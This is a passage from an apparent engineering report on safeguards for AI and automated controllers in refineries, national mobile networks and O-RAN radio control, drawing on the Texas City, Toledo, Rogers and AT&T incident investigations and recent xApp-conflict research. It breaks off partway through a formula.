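At Texas City, an AI controller would have received the same false level and outflow readings as the operator. It could have noticed the contradiction within an hour if it compared the flows with the level, but it would have been misled too if it relied on the level alone. A monitor trained on records of the unit's earlier startups might well have judged the fatal one to be normal. CSB examined 19 startups from the previous five years and found that most had departed from the written procedure. In six of them, one important temperature rose by more than 150°F an hour, compared with 73°F an hour on the day of the accident.

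An ordinary feedback loop would probably have done better than the operator. The startup procedure told operators to set the outlet valve to automatic control at a level of 50%. The false reading was still 78% ten minutes before the overflow, so the loop would have kept opening the valve to bring the level down. The operator closed the valve, partly because he believed he had been told not to send the liquid to storage. He also wanted a high level to avoid losing the flow that protected the furnace. An AI trained to imitate experienced operators would probably have learned the same preference for a high level.

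The instruments at Toledo were more useful. One gauge on the fuel gas drum showed that the liquid had reached the top of its range, while another stopped at about 67% because it was calibrated for a heavier liquid. A program that compared the two could have worked out that the drum probably contained naphtha. At 6:39 p.m., a nearby gas detector reached 100% of the concentration needed for ignition. A configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, but the reading was still available there, and an AI monitoring it could have raised a warning seven minutes before the fire.

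It is much less clear that an AI could have run the crude tower that day. The night coordinator told CSB that he had never seen the refinery operate in that configuration, so a model trained on the refinery's history would have had little relevant data. A well-designed optimiser would have disengaged in the morning, giving the operators more work when they were already overloaded. If it had stayed on, it might have met its own target while making the larger problem worse, as the heavy-crude pump did.

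### Alarm floods

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than a person can respond. The CSB uses a threshold of more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. One failure can cause a flood by pushing many connected measurements past their alarm limits.

The Toledo refinery recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before and just after the fire, or about 52 every 10 minutes and one every 12 seconds. If an alarm takes a minute to deal with, as the threshold implies, one operator could have handled about a fifth of them. The CSB concluded that operators with fewer alarms might have traced the naphtha to its source and stopped it.

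The refinery judged its alarm system by the monthly average number of alarms per 10 minutes, which hides even a flood of this size because 3,712 alarms spread over 30 days add less than one to the average. CSB recommended also measuring how long each flood lasts and its peak alarm rate. The refinery's new owner has since told CSB that it checks alarm floods daily and investigates whenever an operator's console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. CSB closed the recommendation on that basis. This is evidence that the company changed its practice, but it doesn't show whether floods have become shorter.

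Removing alarms to prevent alarm floods is useful only if the important ones work. At Texas City, the operator's problem was a single alarm that failed to sound. A refinery that reduces its alarms therefore has to test the remaining ones more carefully.

### Late handover and lost practice

Both accidents followed a poor handover between shifts. At Texas City, the operator who had filled the tower left before the day operator arrived, and the logbook contained one vague line about the filling. At Toledo, the night shift didn't know about the closed outlet or the options managers had discussed.

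An AI controller can cause the same problem in the middle of a shift. It may correct a growing disturbance until it can no longer compensate, then hand over a plant that is already close to its limit. The level in the naphtha drum at Toledo rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. If an optimiser had been holding that level and had disengaged at 65%, the operator would have had only that long to understand the situation and choose a response. Triggering the handover by the size of the AI's corrections, rather than by the level, would make it happen earlier and give the operator more time. The screen should also show what the AI has been correcting and which valves it has moved.

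Texas City shows what happens when operators rarely practise for unusual conditions, though neither accident shows that automation caused operators to lose their skills. Most training at Texas City took place on the job and covered routine work. BP expected operators to spend five hours a year reviewing startup and shutdown procedures, and they had no simulator. BP had also estimated that running the operator's three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady conditions. CSB cites a finding by Connelly (1997) that upsets more than doubled operators' workload. At that rate, he would have had at least 21 hours of work in a 12-hour shift.

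AI could relieve some of that load, but at the cost of the manual practice that operators need for upsets the AI cannot handle.

### How quickly people took control

The two accidents provide some real response times.

| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Toledo: operators ask to bypass the heat exchanger | Coordinator agrees | 7 minutes |
| Toledo: high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum | Control room asks for a check of the drum | 6 minutes |
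| Toledo: naphtha reaches the first furnace | Coordinator orders a refinery shutdown | 7 minutes |
| Toledo: high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum | Operator closes the valve feeding it | 54 minutes |
| Texas City: first relief valve opens | Operator reduces the heat | 1.5 minutes |
| Texas City: first relief valve opens | Crew shuts off the heat completely | 6 minutes |

People often acted within a few minutes, but their first action usually addressed a symptom. At Toledo, operators began draining the drum about seven minutes after the alarm but didn't close the valve that was filling it until 54 minutes after the alarm. Naphtha took only 11 minutes to flow from the drum to the first furnace. A company that assumes its operators will respond within 10 minutes should therefore specify which response it means.

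These times come from two crews whose accidents CSB investigated, so they cannot show how often operators take over successfully. A refinery could measure that on a simulator by having the AI hand over without warning and recording whether the operator takes the right action before the process reaches its limit. The refinery would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten, which is the failure rate HSE tells designers to assume.

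### Measurements that fail in different ways

A pressure gauge at the bottom of the Texas City tower would have been far better than a second level gauge of the same kind, which would not have helped much if liquid had covered it too. Pressure at the bottom rises with the weight of the liquid above. CSB reported that liquid filling a 148-foot pipe beside the tower raised the pressure at its base by about 43 pounds per square inch. At that rate, 158 feet of liquid would add about 46 pounds per square inch, and the 8 feet shown on the operator's screen only about 2. Hot liquid weighs less, but the difference would still have been obvious.

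The physics strongly supports this safeguard, provided that somebody maintains the gauge. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, BP overfilled a distillation tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. A new level transmitter had failed, and pressure gauges that could have revealed the problem were also not working.

The Toledo refinery's owner now uses an alarm that sounds when the two gauges on the fuel gas drum differ by more than 10 percentage points, which suggests that the drum contains naphtha or a similar liquid. On the day of the fire they differed by about 33 points. The alarm would have alerted the workers to the liquid in the drum, which was what they most needed to know. During a flood of alarms, it would also need a high priority and a specific instruction, such as keeping people away from the drum.

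### A stop control that needs no diagnosis

An operator needs one control to switch off the AI and another to stop the process. At Texas City, switching off a controller would not have opened the outlet or stopped the feed. A useful stop control for that tower would have cut both the feed and the heat with a single command, whether or not the operator believed the level reading. A stop control should also be independent of the AI and of any network it may have to stop. Otherwise, operators can lose access when they need it, as engineers at the Canadian telecom company Rogers did in 2022.

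Operators also need a clear rule for when to intervene. After the fire, Toledo's new owner wrote a procedure that lists the conditions under which operators must shut down the crude tower or put it into circulation. CSB concluded that these rules would have required one of those steps before noon on the day of the fire, more than six hours before anybody died. This is good evidence that the thresholds suited this accident, but it does not show that a busy crew would follow them, particularly if managers wanted to keep the unit running.

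Stopping should therefore cause as little disruption as possible. The Toledo operators diverted naphtha to a bypassed plant because they wanted to save a compressor. If the only alternative to continuing is a full shutdown, people will probably delay it, and the restart afterward brings its own risks. Circulation is a useful intermediate option because it cuts off fresh feed while keeping the unit warm.

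Regular practice should make people quicker to use these controls. An independent panel that reviewed safety at BP's US refineries reported in 2007 that simulators had improved employees' knowledge at the Cherry Point refinery. That is only indirect evidence that they would act faster in an emergency. A plant with an AI controller could schedule manual operation in calm conditions and use a simulator to practise for dangerous ones. The simulator should include false readings, since an operator who trains only with accurate instruments will learn to trust them.

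### Automatic trips where people are too slow

Neither plant had an automatic trip that stopped the feed when the tower became too full. The original plans for Toledo's gas plant included an interlock to close the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high, but a design team may have deleted it in 2016. A comment in the project documents described the interlock as good design but not necessary for safety. CSB concluded that such an interlock would have stopped the overflow automatically. The timing supports this conclusion, because the tower's level reading reached 100% only about 14 minutes after the valve opened, while the operators were busy with other upsets.

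At Texas City, even a trip connected to the faulty transmitter could have worked, because the reading reached 99% during the night, well above the alarm points at 72% and 78%. But operators routinely filled the tower beyond those levels during startup, so they would have had to bypass the trip or change that practice. A practical trip would have needed a gauge that covered more of the tower and a limit above the level operators needed for startup. CSB recommended a safety instrumented system, independent of the normal controls, for a tower whose overflow could kill people.

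Toledo's owner has since limited how far the naphtha valve can open, which reduces the maximum flow from about 30,000 barrels a day to 10,000. It has also installed an automatic drain that opens when the fuel gas drum is 5% full. Both measures work even if nobody has diagnosed the problem, and regardless of whether a person or a machine opened the valve. However, the limit is a setting in the control system, and operators can bypass the drain. If the refinery installs an AI controller, it should not allow the AI to change the limit or bypass the drain.

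## Two national mobile outages: Rogers in 2022 and AT&T in 2024

Unlike a bad valve setting, which usually endangers one part of a refinery, a bad network configuration can disconnect phones across a whole country. This happened to Rogers in Canada on 8 July 2022 and to AT&T in the United States on 22 February 2024. According to the official reports, employees made faulty configuration changes, and conventional automation spread the fault or reacted badly to it. Neither report attributes any part of the outage to AI. The cases are still useful for judging AI controllers because an AI that changes network settings would rely on the same reviews, limits and recovery systems.

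### A deleted filter at Rogers

Rogers' wireless and wireline networks shared one core network, which carried internet, phone and television traffic. The Canadian regulator, the CRTC, hired the consultancy Xona Partners to investigate the outage. According to Xona's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), the outage resulted from how two routing protocols interacted in the shared core.

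Routers use a protocol called BGP to learn routes to other companies' networks, so a full BGP table covers the whole internet. Inside its own network, Rogers used a second protocol, OSPF, in which each router passes what it learns to its neighbours until they all hold the same map. OSPF works well for the limited number of routes inside one company's network. But it is designed so that every router stores and processes every route, so a mistake at one router reaches all the others.

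Rogers was changing how it distributed the addresses of the DNS servers that wireless devices use. To tidy up the configuration, staff deleted a filter on the distribution routers, which sit between customers' access networks and the core. The filter had restricted which BGP routes could pass into OSPF. Without it, the default settings let the full internet routing table into OSPF at 4:43 a.m. The core gateways began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 the routes had exceeded the memory of every core router. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers did not finish restoring it until 7 a.m. the next day.

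When the filter was deleted, Rogers' routers let every route through. A fail-safe device does the opposite, as when a spring-loaded shutoff valve closes because it has lost its air supply. If the routers had blocked by default any route that no rule allowed, the same deletion would probably have made only a few addresses unreachable, which engineers could have fixed in minutes.

Rogers could also have protected its core routers by limiting the number of routes each would accept. A router that exceeds its limit ignores the excess routes or disconnects the neighbour that sent them. For example, a core router that normally holds 10,000 internal routes might have a limit of 20,000. Rogers had not set such a limit. Three distribution routers caused the flood, so a limit might have confined the damage to the customers behind them.

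Rogers described the cause differently. It said in its *Response to RFIs* (2022), sent to the CRTC two weeks after the outage, that its two router manufacturers protect their equipment from overload in different ways, and that these differences were "at the heart of the outage". Xona Partners replied that this was not a compatibility problem, because many operators combine the same two makes and the industry has documented how to do it. Xona's explanation is more convincing. The differences mattered only because Rogers had not configured the protection that each make needed.

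Redundancy did not help in this common-cause failure, because all the core routers received the same flood of routes and a spare would have crashed too. Rogers had also divided its network into regions to contain faults, but OSPF carried the routes across those boundaries. Xona found no design flaw in the architecture, which it considered typical of a large operator. This implies that other operators' networks, even well-built ones, could also fail completely because of one deleted filter.

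### A risk rating that fell after earlier successes

The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first change high risk and later ones medium. By the sixth phase, its risk-assessment algorithm had lowered the rating to low because the earlier phases had succeeded. The change therefore did not require extra scrutiny, senior approval or a laboratory test. Xona says only that the algorithm gives weight to prior success, and does not indicate that it used machine learning.

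The earlier successes were only weak evidence. Even if all the phases had been equally risky, five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% per phase, at the 95% confidence level.

Success does say something about the people doing the work. Suppose half of all project teams are careful and fail in 1% of phases, while the other half are careless and fail in 20%. A team chosen at random then has a 10.5% chance of failing in its next phase. After five successes, the probability that the team is careless falls to

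$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^5}{0.5 \times 0.8^5 + 0.5 \times 0.99^5} \approx 0.26$$

and the chance of failure in the sixth phase falls to about 5.9%. In this invented example, five successes do not even halve the risk. Moving from high to low suggests a much larger reduction.

The calculation also assumes that every phase tests the same weakness. At Rogers, the core routers probably lacked a route limit throughout the upgrade, but nothing went wrong until a change sent them too many routes. A phase without such a change would have succeeded with or without a limit, so its success was no evidence that the routers could handle too many routes.

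A risk rating should also reflect how much damage a failure could do, and past success does not reduce that damage. If an earlier phase could have disconnected 10,000 customers and the sixth could disconnect 12 million, their expected harm would be equal only if the sixth were 1,200 times less likely to fail. Xona found that Rogers had overlooked the danger of changing routes that affect the core, and that normal industry practice is to treat such a change as high risk and test it in a laboratory first.

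Companies could make the same mistake when they decide how much freedom to give an AI controller. ENEOS Materials ran its model in advisory mode for six months before letting it control the valves, which was reasonable because the model kept making the same kind of decision on the same column. A network controller that makes 1,000 small changes a day would have 7,000 successes after a week. If all of them adjusted the capacity of individual cells, they would provide almost no evidence about whether the controller could safely edit a route filter.

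Rogers has since replaced its algorithm. According to Xona, the new one would have put the July change in a "restricted" category and rated it high risk. That is encouraging but expected, since Rogers designed the algorithm after the outage. Xona warned that the algorithm is complex and that its quality will become clear only with use. A fixed rule requiring a laboratory test for every change to core routing, whatever the project's record, would be easier to verify.

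### Repairs that depended on the failed network

Engineers configure and repair routers through a management network. At Rogers, this network depended on the core that had failed. Remote staff could not reach the routers, and the network operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Most employees also used Rogers phones and home internet, so they struggled to contact one another.

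The first staff reached the operations centre about two hours after the change. After nearly five hours, Rogers began sending SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites, and it sent technicians to some sites to connect to the routers in person. Its chief technology officer had called his counterparts at the rival operators Bell and TELUS at 6 a.m. to warn them about possible cyberattacks, so he evidently could not rule one out.

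Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Its engineers could not read the routers' error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, two of which they suspected. They began by reversing one of the two and concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that had flooded them. At Toledo, operators similarly drained a drum before they found the valve that was filling it.

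AT&T reversed its faulty change in close to two hours. It may have been faster partly because its engineers still had access to the network, as the US investigators do not report that they were locked out. But AT&T may also have had fewer changes to consider as the cause, so it is unclear how many of the 14 hours Rogers would have saved with a separate management network alone. Making one risky change per night would also have reduced the delay, with almost no drawback except a longer project.

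Rogers has now built a management network with its own equipment, and at some locations it uses connections from other companies. This protects against a failed core only if the management network doesn't depend on the core. For example, engineers could still be locked out if they need a login server or an address directory on the main network. The most convincing test would be to disconnect a site from the core and have engineers repair a router there. Rogers told Xona that it had held tabletop drills, in which staff talk through an imagined outage, but Xona wanted more than that. Rogers had also held drills before 2022, and they had not revealed the missing phones or backup links.

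An AI system that diagnoses faults needs the same separate access. If it had received router logs through the core, it would have lost them when the engineers did.

### AT&T's automatic protection mode

AT&T's automatic defence against spreading faults disconnected its customers. The FCC, the US telecom regulator, explains what happened in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), which gives times in US Central time.

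At 2:42 a.m., during routine maintenance, an employee added a new element to the live network to expand its capacity. Another employee had configured the element incorrectly. The next element downstream lacked controls that could have stopped the error, so it passed the error further into the network. This triggered a protection mode that cut the radio towers off from the equipment handling voice and 5G data. By 2:45, AT&T's network had disconnected every device.

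The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices. More than 92 million voice calls failed, and over 25,000 emergency calls did not get through. The call totals may include the same person several times, since someone who called five times would add five failed calls if none connected.

The protection mode worked as AT&T had designed it. The FCC says it was meant to stop significant failures from cascading into other systems, though its report does not estimate what those failures would have been. The outage might have been worse without the mode. It resembled a refinery trip, but a mobile network cannot safely switch everything off.

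Before choosing such a response, a designer can compare the harm it would cause with the harm from the fault itself. Disconnecting 125 million devices for 12 hours means up to 1.5 billion device-hours of lost service, though AT&T's actual total was lower because many customers reconnected by early morning. Suppose that, without the protection mode, the fault would have disabled a tenth of the devices for two days. The loss would have been 600 million device-hours, so the protection would have done more harm than the fault. If the fault would have disabled every device for a day, the protection would have been worthwhile. These fault scenarios are invented, but an operator should be able to estimate the figures for its own network.

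A staged response would usually be better. The network could first isolate the element that engineers had just added, then the equipment connected to it, and then one region. National disconnection would be the last step. However, a fast fault may spread while the first steps are failing. Rogers' core gateways began to fail within two minutes, so each step would have to take seconds and work without human approval.

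Automatic protection can also fail to act when it is needed. In August 2024, AT&T settled an FCC case about a different outage. RCR Wireless News' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice* reports that a contractor's technician had accidentally disabled part of the network, and AT&T's system did not adjust automatically. More than 400 emergency calls failed in an hour and 14 minutes. An operator that made its protection less sensitive after February 2024 could have more outages of this kind, so it should test with both a fault that should trigger the protection and one that should not.

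### Reconnecting 125 million devices

Removing the faulty element did not restore service, because every device had to register with the network again. To register a phone, the core has to identify the subscriber, check that the SIM card is genuine and record where the phone is. Phones normally register at different times, but on 22 February they all tried at once, and the FCC found that the requests far exceeded what AT&T's systems could handle. Full restoration took at least 12 hours, most of it after the rollback.

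If 125 million registrations were spread evenly over ten hours, they would average about 3,500 a second. The real rate would have varied widely, and the FCC does not publish it.

Repeated attempts make the load much heavier than that average. Suppose the core can complete 5,000 registrations a second. It would need about seven hours to register all the phones, even if each sent only one request. But if every waiting phone tries again each minute, the core receives about 2 million requests a second. If rejecting a request takes 1% of the work of completing a registration, the rejections alone need four times the core's capacity. The core then completes almost no registrations, and any phone whose registration times out partway through has to start again, which wastes the work already done.

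Admission control prevents this by limiting how many requests reach the core. In this example, base stations would let through about one attempt in 400 at first and a larger share as phones connected. The limit has to act at the edge of the network because the core would still be overloaded if it had to receive and refuse each request.

Operators can also stagger reconnection by region. If AT&T had divided its devices into ten equal groups, the example core could have registered each group in about 42 minutes. The first group would have had service within the hour, although the last would still have waited seven hours. Phones can also reduce the load by waiting longer after each failed attempt. If a phone starts with a one-minute wait and doubles it each time, the wait reaches about an hour after six doublings. With all the phones waiting that long between attempts, the core would receive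 about 33,000 requests a second, and rejecting them would take less than a tenth of its capacity. The waits need to vary randomly so that phones do not keep retrying at the same time. Long waits also mean that some phones will stay disconnected after the core has room for them.

None of these methods can restore service faster than the core's capacity allows. Reconnecting everybody within an hour would take about 35,000 registrations a second, seven times the capacity in the example, and most of the equipment needed for that would be idle on a normal day. An alternative is a protection mode that suspends traffic but keeps the record of who is registered, so that most phones don't have to register again. That would work only if the records were still correct after the fault.

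AT&T prioritized FirstNet, the network for police, firefighters and other emergency services, and had its infrastructure working again by 5 a.m. Engineers then turned off access to congested systems and restarted some of them. AT&T judged registrations normal at 12:30 p.m. and told the media at 2:10 p.m. that it had restored service for all affected customers. However, the FCC found that congestion caused some emergency calls to fail throughout the afternoon.

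Rogers handled this stage better because a wireless outage of almost 22 hours in April 2021 had led it to prepare to add subscribers gradually. In July 2022 it restored the central and eastern regions first and throttled the equipment that registers phones. Xona Partners concluded that this made the recovery smoother. The outage still lasted about 12 hours after Rogers found the cause, though Rogers also had to restart its routers in that time. Xona also noted that Rogers had strengthened its mobile network after the 2021 outage but had not fully extended the improvements to the core that failed in 2022.

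### Emergency calls on a partly working network

A phone that loses its own network can usually make an emergency call through another operator. During the Rogers outage this often failed because the radio towers kept working after the core network had crashed. Phones could still detect a Rogers signal, so they did not automatically switch to Bell or TELUS. Some calls succeeded on Rogers' older 2G and 3G equipment when the core was briefly available, and some newer phones searched for another network on their own.

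AT&T's customers had a similar problem. Phones in SOS mode can call emergency services without registering, but the calls could go through only if the phone had attached to another company's tower instead of AT&T's.

A base station should therefore respond differently to losing the core than to losing the RIC, because staying on the air without the core can leave callers worse off than switching off. Xona suggests signals that tell phones when emergency calling is unavailable, so that they look for another network. Older phones may not respond to these signals, so Xona wants operators to test this situation with the phones people already own.

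Moving every subscriber to other networks also has risks. Rogers had more than 10 million wireless subscribers, and Xona said it was unknown whether the other operators could have taken them, even for calls alone. A base station that redirected its phones after losing contact with the core network for only a few seconds could send thousands of them back and forth between networks needlessly. It would be safer to wait perhaps a minute or two and then redirect emergency calls first.

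AT&T's 4G equipment could still broadcast public emergency alerts during the outage, and it sent six. Rogers could receive alerts from the national system but could not deliver them to its wireless customers. This suggests that separating a small emergency function from the systems most likely to fail can be worthwhile, even if the operator cannot afford to duplicate the whole network.

### What each company changed

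| Safeguard | Rogers in 2022 | AT&T in 2024 | Changes reported since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the change | Audit missed the error, and the low rating removed senior approval | Company rules required peer review, but nobody did it | Rogers added audits and approvals; AT&T blocks maintenance until staff confirm the review |
| Laboratory test | Not required at a low rating | Did not find the error | Rogers expanded its tests; the FCC lists no specific change at AT&T |
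| Limit at the next element | Missing on the core routers | Missing on the downstream element | Both companies installed limits |
| Management access | Depended on the failed core | No loss reported | Rogers built a separate management network |
| Recovery capacity | Throttled registrations | Registration requests overwhelmed the systems | The FCC lists no specific increase at AT&T |

The limit at the next element has the strongest support. Xona concluded that a route limit on the core routers could have prevented the Rogers outage, and the FCC said that proper controls on the downstream element would have prevented AT&T's. The investigations were separate and concerned different equipment. Such a limit works the same way whether an employee or an AI controller made the change. AT&T scanned its network for other elements without these controls and began installing them within 48 hours. If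 it could start that quickly, the controls were probably not expensive.

Xona put more weight on people, calling diligence in following the improved procedures the most effective way to avoid a repeat. AT&T's experience is a reason to doubt that, because the company already required peer review and one employee still loaded another's unreviewed work. AT&T's new rule is stronger because maintenance cannot start until somebody confirms the review, but it cannot ensure that the reviewer looked carefully.

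In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), the FCC reminded operators to test changes in a laboratory, check them before and after installation, and prepare a plan for reversing them. It said that these practices had all existed for almost a decade or more, and that following them would likely have prevented or reduced the AT&T outage.

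A laboratory test can miss a fault if the laboratory doesn't closely resemble the live network. A test at Rogers would have revealed the missing limit only if the test routers had received something close to the full internet table. AT&T's tests either did not resemble the live network closely enough or did not include this error. Engineers can't fit 125 million phones in a laboratory, but they can simulate enough of them to find how many registrations each server can handle before it slows down. The FCC mentions further work on resilience in its account of AT&T's improvements, and this may include registration capacity. If it doesn't, recovery from another fault that disconnects everybody could take just as long.

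Rogers also automated parts of its process for preparing changes to reduce manual errors. Xona supported this but advised the company to keep auditing the tools, because errors or poor data could cause the automation itself to trigger outages. Such auditing matters even more for a learned model, because its errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed script.

The largest project at Rogers is a separate core for its wireless network, planned to cost 261 million Canadian dollars. A fault like the one in 2022 would then disable phones or home internet, but not both. Xona pointed out that this assumes Rogers does not make the same upgrade to both cores at once. Using one configuration template or one AI controller for both would bring back much of the shared risk.

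It is hard to tell how far the work has progressed. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) told Rogers that its measures had addressed the cause of the outage, and noted the company's confirmation that it had carried out all of Xona's further recommendations. But MobileSyrup (2024) reported at the same time that Rogers was still separating the cores and that the CRTC wanted updates. Xona had based its assessment mainly on answers from Rogers and meetings with the company, and the public version has many deletions. When the CRTC asked which passages were confidential, Rogers claimed confidentiality for its entire reply, which the CRTC's *Staff Letter addressed to Jason Ball* called "highly unusual". Other operators can copy the general remedies, but they cannot see what limits Rogers set on its routers or how it tested them.

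## AI applications that compete to control a radio network

Rogers and AT&T each lost service nationwide after a faulty change. Programs with different goals that control the same radio equipment can also cause problems, even when each change is reasonable on its own.

An open radio access network (O-RAN) makes this competition more likely because an operator can combine control applications from different suppliers. These are slower rApps, which run in the management system, and faster xApps, which run on the RAN intelligent controller (RIC). A company that supplies a whole network can make its control programs compatible during design, but Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *xTRUCE* that separate xApp suppliers cannot.

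Suppose one xApp saves energy and another maintains coverage. At night, the energy xApp cuts a cell's transmit power because few people are using it. Phones at the edge of the cell then report a weak signal, so the coverage xApp raises the power again. The base station follows the latest command, so the result depends on timing. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the setting can oscillate if both xApps send commands at the same rate. If one sends a command every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster xApp prevails, even if the operator cares more about the slower one's goal.

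### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The power example is a direct conflict, in which two xApps give the same setting different values. The RIC can detect it by comparing the commands.

In an indirect conflict, the xApps change different settings that affect the same measure of performance. In an example from Cinemre and colleagues, one xApp tries to balance the load by adjusting the signal offset at which phones change cells, while another tilts the antenna to increase capacity. Both changes move the boundary between cells. To detect such a conflict, the RIC needs a record of which settings affect which measures.

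In an implicit conflict, xApps with different goals change different settings but affect each other in a way that nobody has recorded. For example, an energy xApp may switch off some radio units while a slice-management xApp is trying to find capacity for a high-bandwidth service. The operator may notice only when the service deteriorates.

Conflicts can also start above the xApps. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an xApp that receives two policies it cannot satisfy together, and an operator who requests two incompatible goals. Coordinating the xApps cannot solve the second problem, because the operator has to relax or drop a goal.

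O-RAN's specifications provide for a function in the RIC that resolves conflicts, but do not specify how it should choose between commands. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, which would handle the power example in different ways.

| Safeguard | Response to the power conflict | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Reveals that the two xApps move the power in opposite directions | Live conditions differ from the test |
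| Priority rule | Applies the coverage xApp's command and rejects the other | The preferred xApp is wrong |
| Digital twin | Simulates several power levels and picks the best | The simulation no longer matches the network |
| Arbiter | Calculates a power level within fixed limits | The limits or the measurements are wrong |

### Testing xApps before deployment

An operator can run each xApp alone in a test network and record its behaviour as a statistical profile. Brach del Prever and colleagues combined such profiles to predict how two xApps would behave together, which avoids much of the testing. A catalogue of 17 xApps, the number in Li and colleagues' study, needs 17 profiles but contains 136 pairs and more than 130,000 combinations.

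The prediction gives more weight to an xApp that sends commands more often. If an energy xApp acts every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp every 10 seconds, the energy xApp's profile gets a weight of

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/10} \approx 83\%$$

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested this with one base station and three users on Colosseum, which connects real radio equipment through emulated radio channels. When run separately, the two xApps allocated very different numbers of resource blocks, the small units of spectrum that a base station divides among its users. The users' throughput differed much less, probably because they requested only 0.5 to 2 megabits a second (Mbit/s) and the smaller allocation was often enough. The same conflict could do more harm in a busy cell.

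The throughput predictions were close to the measurements, with a gap of 0.08 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different ones). For resource blocks, the gap reached 0.45 when the energy xApp sent commands more often. That xApp lowered the allocation in small steps and always left enough for users' requests, so when the other xApp was also running, the allocation rarely fell as low as predicted. Operators most need to test combinations of xApps that respond strongly to each other's effects, but Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that their method may be less accurate for these.

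### A priority rule on a small testbed

In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a priority rule with real radio transmission. Their network had one indoor base station, three Samsung phones and two slices, one of which had priority. One xApp gave the priority slice more resource blocks when more phones used it, and the other divided the blocks equally. Both sent commands every 10 seconds.

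With one phone on each slice, both xApps split the blocks equally. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first xApp's formula gave that slice 58% of the blocks, while the second xApp still gave it 50%. Without a rule, the allocation alternated between these two values. The rule made the RIC reject the second xApp's command whenever it conflicted with the first's.

Sultana and colleagues ran the test 10 times with the rule and 10 times without it. The average standard deviation of the phones' throughput fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbit/s. Throughput was steadier in every run with the rule than in any run without it, so the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. Average throughput was about the same, at 15.1 Mbit/s with the rule and 14.2 without.

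In one run without the rule, the throughput of the phone on the ordinary slice swung between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s. The slice's share varied only between 42% and 50%, which should have changed the phone's throughput by about a fifth. The repeated reconfiguration may therefore have disrupted traffic in some other way, and simply limiting how often the setting could change might have helped.

The rule makes the network steadier, but it doesn't check whether the preferred xApp's commands are right. If that xApp had a faulty formula, the RIC would apply its commands just as consistently. The test used fixed formulas instead of learned models and covered only a direct conflict. Cinemre and colleagues suggest a scheduler that chooses which xApps to activate in the current conditions, since two xApps may conflict at some times and work well together at others. They tested it only in simulation.

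### A digital twin that no longer matches the network

A digital twin is a simulated copy of the network. Before the RIC changes a cell's power, the twin can estimate the effect of each possible level. These estimates allow a compromise between the xApps, but outdated information in the twin may lead to a bad one.

*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with seven simulated cells. An energy xApp requested a transmit power of 0.01 watts for the central cell, and a coverage xApp requested about 40 watts. A digital twin scored 21 power levels ranging from one request to the other, using the total throughput of all seven cells minus a penalty for power. More power in the central cell causes more interference for its neighbours, so the level with the highest score often lay between the two requests.

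Their method checks the twin by comparing the score it predicted with the score the network achieved. It keeps a running average of the error:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,e$$

Here $e$ is the absolute value of the latest error. If the average reaches 1, the method stops following the twin and returns to the power level that has scored highest on the live network. If the average starts at zero, a constant error of 5 raises it to 1.5 in one step and triggers the switch. A constant error of 1.2 takes six steps, and one of 0.9 never triggers it.

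Almohammedi and colleagues made the twin inaccurate by changing its power values for the neighbouring cells. They measured regret, the difference between the best possible score and the score achieved. When the twin's values were ten times the neighbours' real power, following it without monitoring gave an average regret of 11.19, compared with 0.55 for the monitored method. The test used a small power penalty, so almost all of the difference came from lost throughput. The network carried about 53 Mbit/s with the unmonitored twin and 64 Mbit/s with the monitored one.

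Averaged over all levels of twin error and seven power penalties, regret was 15.9% of the gap between the best and worst scores for the unmonitored twin and 1.7% for the monitored one. Always choosing the lowest power gave 4.6%, so an operator that doesn't check its twin could do worse than one that has no twin and follows this crude rule.

The test favoured the fallback because only the twin changed, while the live network stayed the same. The twin was also perfectly accurate for the first 10 steps, so the method could find a power level that stayed good for the rest of the run. Real twins often become outdated because the network has changed. If a neighbouring cell fails or a crowd arrives, the old power level may be as unsuitable as the twin's advice. Almohammedi and colleagues acknowledge that a quickly changing network would need more exploration or a way to discard old results. They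 also chose the error threshold using the same runs they used to report performance, so it might work less well on new runs.

A high total score also does not ensure that any particular person has service. A power level could increase total throughput while leaving a phone at the edge of the cell without enough signal for a call. An operator that wants to guarantee a minimum level of service has to enforce it separately.

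### How xTRUCE chooses an action

xTRUCE enforces such minimums with an arbiter in the RIC, and no xApp can command the base station directly. Instead, each xApp submits a structured proposal, such as a target data rate for a user or a cap on a cell's power consumption, and marks it as hard or soft. A gateway discards proposals that have expired, have the wrong format or fall outside the xApp's authority. It does not judge whether a target is sensible, and the arbiter assumes that any target could be wrong.

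The arbiter never relaxes physical limits, such as the cell's maximum power, or the operator's rules. These rules include minimum data rates for protected users and limits on how far power or spectrum shares may change at once. The arbiter may relax the xApps' targets if the network cannot meet them all.

The calculation has two stages. Stage I considers only actions that satisfy the physical limits and operator rules, and looks for those that come closest to the hard targets. The operator ranks these targets in priority classes. For each class $\ell$, the arbiter minimises

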